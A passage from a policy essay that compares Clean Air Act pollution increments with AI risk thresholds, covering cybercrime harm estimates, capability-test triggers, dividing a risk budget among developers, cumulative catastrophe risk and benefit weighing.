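Small contributions can also escape the limit. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010) introduced increments for these finer particles, along with levels below which a plant's contribution counted as insignificant. According to *Circuit Court Decision on PM2.5 SILs and SMCs*, a plant in most areas passed if it added less than 0.3 micrograms to the yearly average. But fourteen plants that each added 0.29 would together exceed the increment of 4. The levels were later challenged in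 court. Their weakness, shared by "no meaningful increase" in an AI company's policy, is that they excuse each small addition without counting it toward a total.

Some sources use up the increment without needing this kind of permit. The EPA approved a programme in Alaska that could let a small new source open even where the air was already over its limit. The EPA said it would make sure the state corrected any violation afterwards. A state governor can also ask for an exemption for a non-profit hospital or university.

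The accounting also comes under political pressure. When Wyoming's surface coal mines looked likely to exceed their dust limit, the state proposed not counting the air over large areas around them. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to correct any models that significantly overpredicted dust from such mines. Thirty years after the programme began, the EPA was still proposing to clarify how companies should calculate their use of the increment. In May 2026 it proposed changing a definition in its permit rules so that companies could build AI data centres faster, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026).

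The limit has still stopped some pollution. Craig Oren, another law professor, reported in 1988 that it had mostly affected single plants that would have used up a whole day's sulphur dioxide increment, often because they stood in valleys and their smoke blew straight into a hillside. So the programme had limited some very large polluters, which is easier than tracking the combined effect of many small ones.

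### A common unit for AI risk

A regulator can add up the micrograms of pollution from a steelworks and a power station, but AI developers have no agreed unit of risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss what such a unit might be. A risk threshold limits risk directly. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for release decisions.

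*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts the calculation for cyberattacks. It divides attacks into types, such as phishing and ransomware, and for each type multiplies yearly attempts, chance of success and average harm, both with and without AI help. It then adds up the differences and adjusts the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights.

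They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI help costs the world about $500 billion a year. They estimate that expected harm would rise by $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They compare this increase with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a company would have to restrict the model until attackers' effective access was about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

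The same result looks much less alarming as a percentage, since $67.9 billion is a 14% increase in cybercrime. The release would be allowed under a 20% limit on the increase but not under a $1 billion limit. The $1 billion is also an awkward comparison because in California's law it refers to damage from a single incident, while nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where each incident is fairly small. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference.

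The inputs are much weaker than the EPA's. The $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm changes in proportion, from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other values themselves, including how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm. They also count only the help AI gives attackers. If the same model helped defenders prevent 14% of existing cybercrime, total losses would not rise. Even if AI cancelled all the extra harm from the common crimes, $18 billion would remain from more skilled attackers, so they conclude that public access would exceed the reference. That conclusion seems fairly robust given their assumptions, but the figures are too uncertain to serve as a legal limit. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

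Their proposed trigger for stronger safeguards is therefore based on a test rather than on the dollar figures. In the test, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six, while earlier models never did. A common trigger would have applied to both models. Under the companies' own policies, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's better result triggered nothing, although the company could still choose to restrict the model.

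One lucky success can set off the trigger, although Anterola and colleagues meant to prevent this. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the interval they chose, a single success always puts it above zero. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. They do want the number of attempts fixed in advance, and a regulator would have to fix the same number for every company. A better rule would require the lower end to be above, say, 5%.

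### Who would keep the account

These thresholds apply to one model at a time. Ten models that each added $900 million of expected harm would all stay below $1 billion, but together they could add $9 billion. To limit the total, someone would have to measure it, set the budget and decide how much of it each developer could use.

Most of the necessary data belong to the developers. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to check a claim about restricted access, including how often banned customers get through identity checks, how easily attackers get around a model's refusals and how well the company protects the weights. Outsiders can run the simulated network attack, but not these checks. Anterola and colleagues add that no existing body can enforce a common threshold. California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but not for missing a standard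 shared with its competitors. Anterola and colleagues see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to California's law as possible ways to enforce one.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately define how much risk is acceptable. That seems right, because otherwise developers would decide how much risk they may impose on other people. But a national regulator can't control the total risk. If a foreign company published an open-weight model that used up the entire allowance, the regulator would have to refuse every domestic release or let the total exceed the limit. American states have a milder version of this problem when air pollution crosses their borders. If they disagree, the EPA lets each use half of the increment at the state line, but no one has the authority to impose such a split on AI developers in different countries.

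Dividing a budget among developers is harder than dividing an increment among factories. Air regulators mostly allocate increments first come, first served, which the EPA has said may not be adequate in the long run. New York had a policy that no project should take more than 25% of a yearly increment without special clearance. A similar cap would stop one AI company from using the whole budget, but it wouldn't address the fact that harms from AI often don't add up the way pollution does.

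Suppose two equally capable models would each let criminals do $10 billion of harm, and the criminals need only one, so the total is $10 billion whether one model is released or both. If a regulator counts the harm each release adds against a total budget, the first developer uses $10 billion of the budget and the second uses nothing. If the first developer then withdraws its model, the harm remains, and the regulator should attribute all of it to the second developer, which has changed nothing. The regulator could instead divide the harm equally among the developers. But with ten such models, each developer's share would be only $1 billion, so every model could look acceptable while the total stayed at $10 billion. The regulator would have to apply any limit to the total before dividing it.

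Basing a model's share of an AI budget on its actual use might work better for closed models. Every few months, a company would report how many people used its model and how often misuse got past its safeguards, and it could reduce its share by improving those safeguards. This approach wouldn't work for open weights. A factory's share of the increment becomes available again when the factory closes, but an open-weight model could use part of the budget for as long as people kept copies. A regulator would have to count that whole period against the budget at the time of release.

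Critics of marginal risk, who worry that small steps could add up to a large increase, have mentioned a simpler limit on how fast each developer may increase risk, though they had not seen anyone propose one. The closest proposal may be from Anterola and colleagues, who suggest that a model that automates AI research would trigger stronger safeguards if it broke the existing trend in AI progress. This limits the speed of progress rather than risk, and it allows any amount of progress that stays on trend.

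A limit on the rate of increase would have to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each raised total risk by 1% a month, it would more than triple in a year. Such a limit would also allow risk to grow forever. The air-pollution programme is stricter in this respect, because its increment is a fixed amount that does not grow from year to year.

AI regulators could copy one part of the programme without measuring a total. Every large new plant must use the best available controls, taking cost into account, even if the area has plenty of its increment left. The AI equivalent would require each company to use the best safeguards that its competitors have shown to be practical, whereas the company clauses on rivals have the opposite effect.

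### When a risk never rises

Even a budget that worked perfectly would only stop the total from rising. Suppose AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, and no release ever increases it. Each release passes a test of "no increase". The chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Keeping the risk over a century to 1% would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%. A "no increase" rule sets no such limit, unlike the railway test, which divides a yearly risk of death among twenty technical systems.

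The 63% assumes that the risk is independent from year to year, which may be too pessimistic. Perhaps nobody knows whether this kind of AI is dangerous, and the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but because there is an even chance that the AI poses no risk, the total over a century falls to 43%, which is still far too high for most people to accept.

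A falling risk changes the result much more. If the annual risk starts at 1% and drops by a tenth every year, the total chance of catastrophe stays below 10% however long people use AI. A regulator who has to tolerate a high risk at first could therefore require it to fall on a fixed schedule.

A constant level of ordinary harm is easier to accept. If cybercrime costs $500 billion every year, people can still recover from one year's losses before the next, and they get the benefits of computers in return. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would end those benefits too.

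### When the benefits are worth the risk

The opposite complaint is that a limit on added risk can be too strict. Suppose a new medical model would save 1,000 lives a year through earlier diagnosis and cause five deaths through misuse. A rule against any increase in misuse deaths would forbid its release, and 995 more people would die each year. Refusing the model would be a serious mistake, unless the developer could soon remove the danger without losing much of the benefit.

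A rule that counts benefits can also work over many releases in a row. If each release does more good than harm compared with the world just before it, then ten such releases leave the world better off overall, even though each one raised the risk.

For this to work, companies have to judge benefits and risks against the same baseline. Suppose two medical models already on the market save 990 of those 1,000 lives, and a third would save the other ten. Its developer might say that the third model adds hardly any risk because criminals already have the other two, then take credit for all 1,000 lives. A developer that counts only the added risk should count only the ten added lives. The same applies to a company that claims large benefits for a chatbot much like its rivals'.

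Anthropic weighs benefits against risks in its Risk Reports, so it can conclude that a significant risk is worth taking, as long as it explains why. Meta said in its February 2025 policy that it also considers benefits. But under that policy, Meta would not release a model it had placed in its high-risk category until it had reduced the danger, however large the benefit.

Meta's approach is stricter as written, because it treats some risks as too high whatever the benefits. In practice, the limit depends on how Meta decides which models pose those risks, and its test for the most dangerous ones is permissive. Anthropic's approach is more flexible and gives outsiders more to criticise, but it has no fixed limit, so a sufficiently optimistic view of the benefits could justify almost any risk. Under both policies, the company that profits from the release weighs the risks and benefits, and many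 of the people who could be harmed have no say.

The Clean Air Act deals with benefits differently. It allows some deterioration so that clean areas can have new industry, and states can consider the economic growth they want when they decide how much of an increment to give one plant. But a company can't exceed the increment by arguing that its factory is unusually valuable. If an area wants more industry than its increment allows, the state can ask the EPA to move the area to a class with a larger increment, which for PM10 would double the yearly increment from 17 micrograms to 34. The governor and local governments representing most of the area's residents must approve. Stensvaag found no sign that any area had ever done so.
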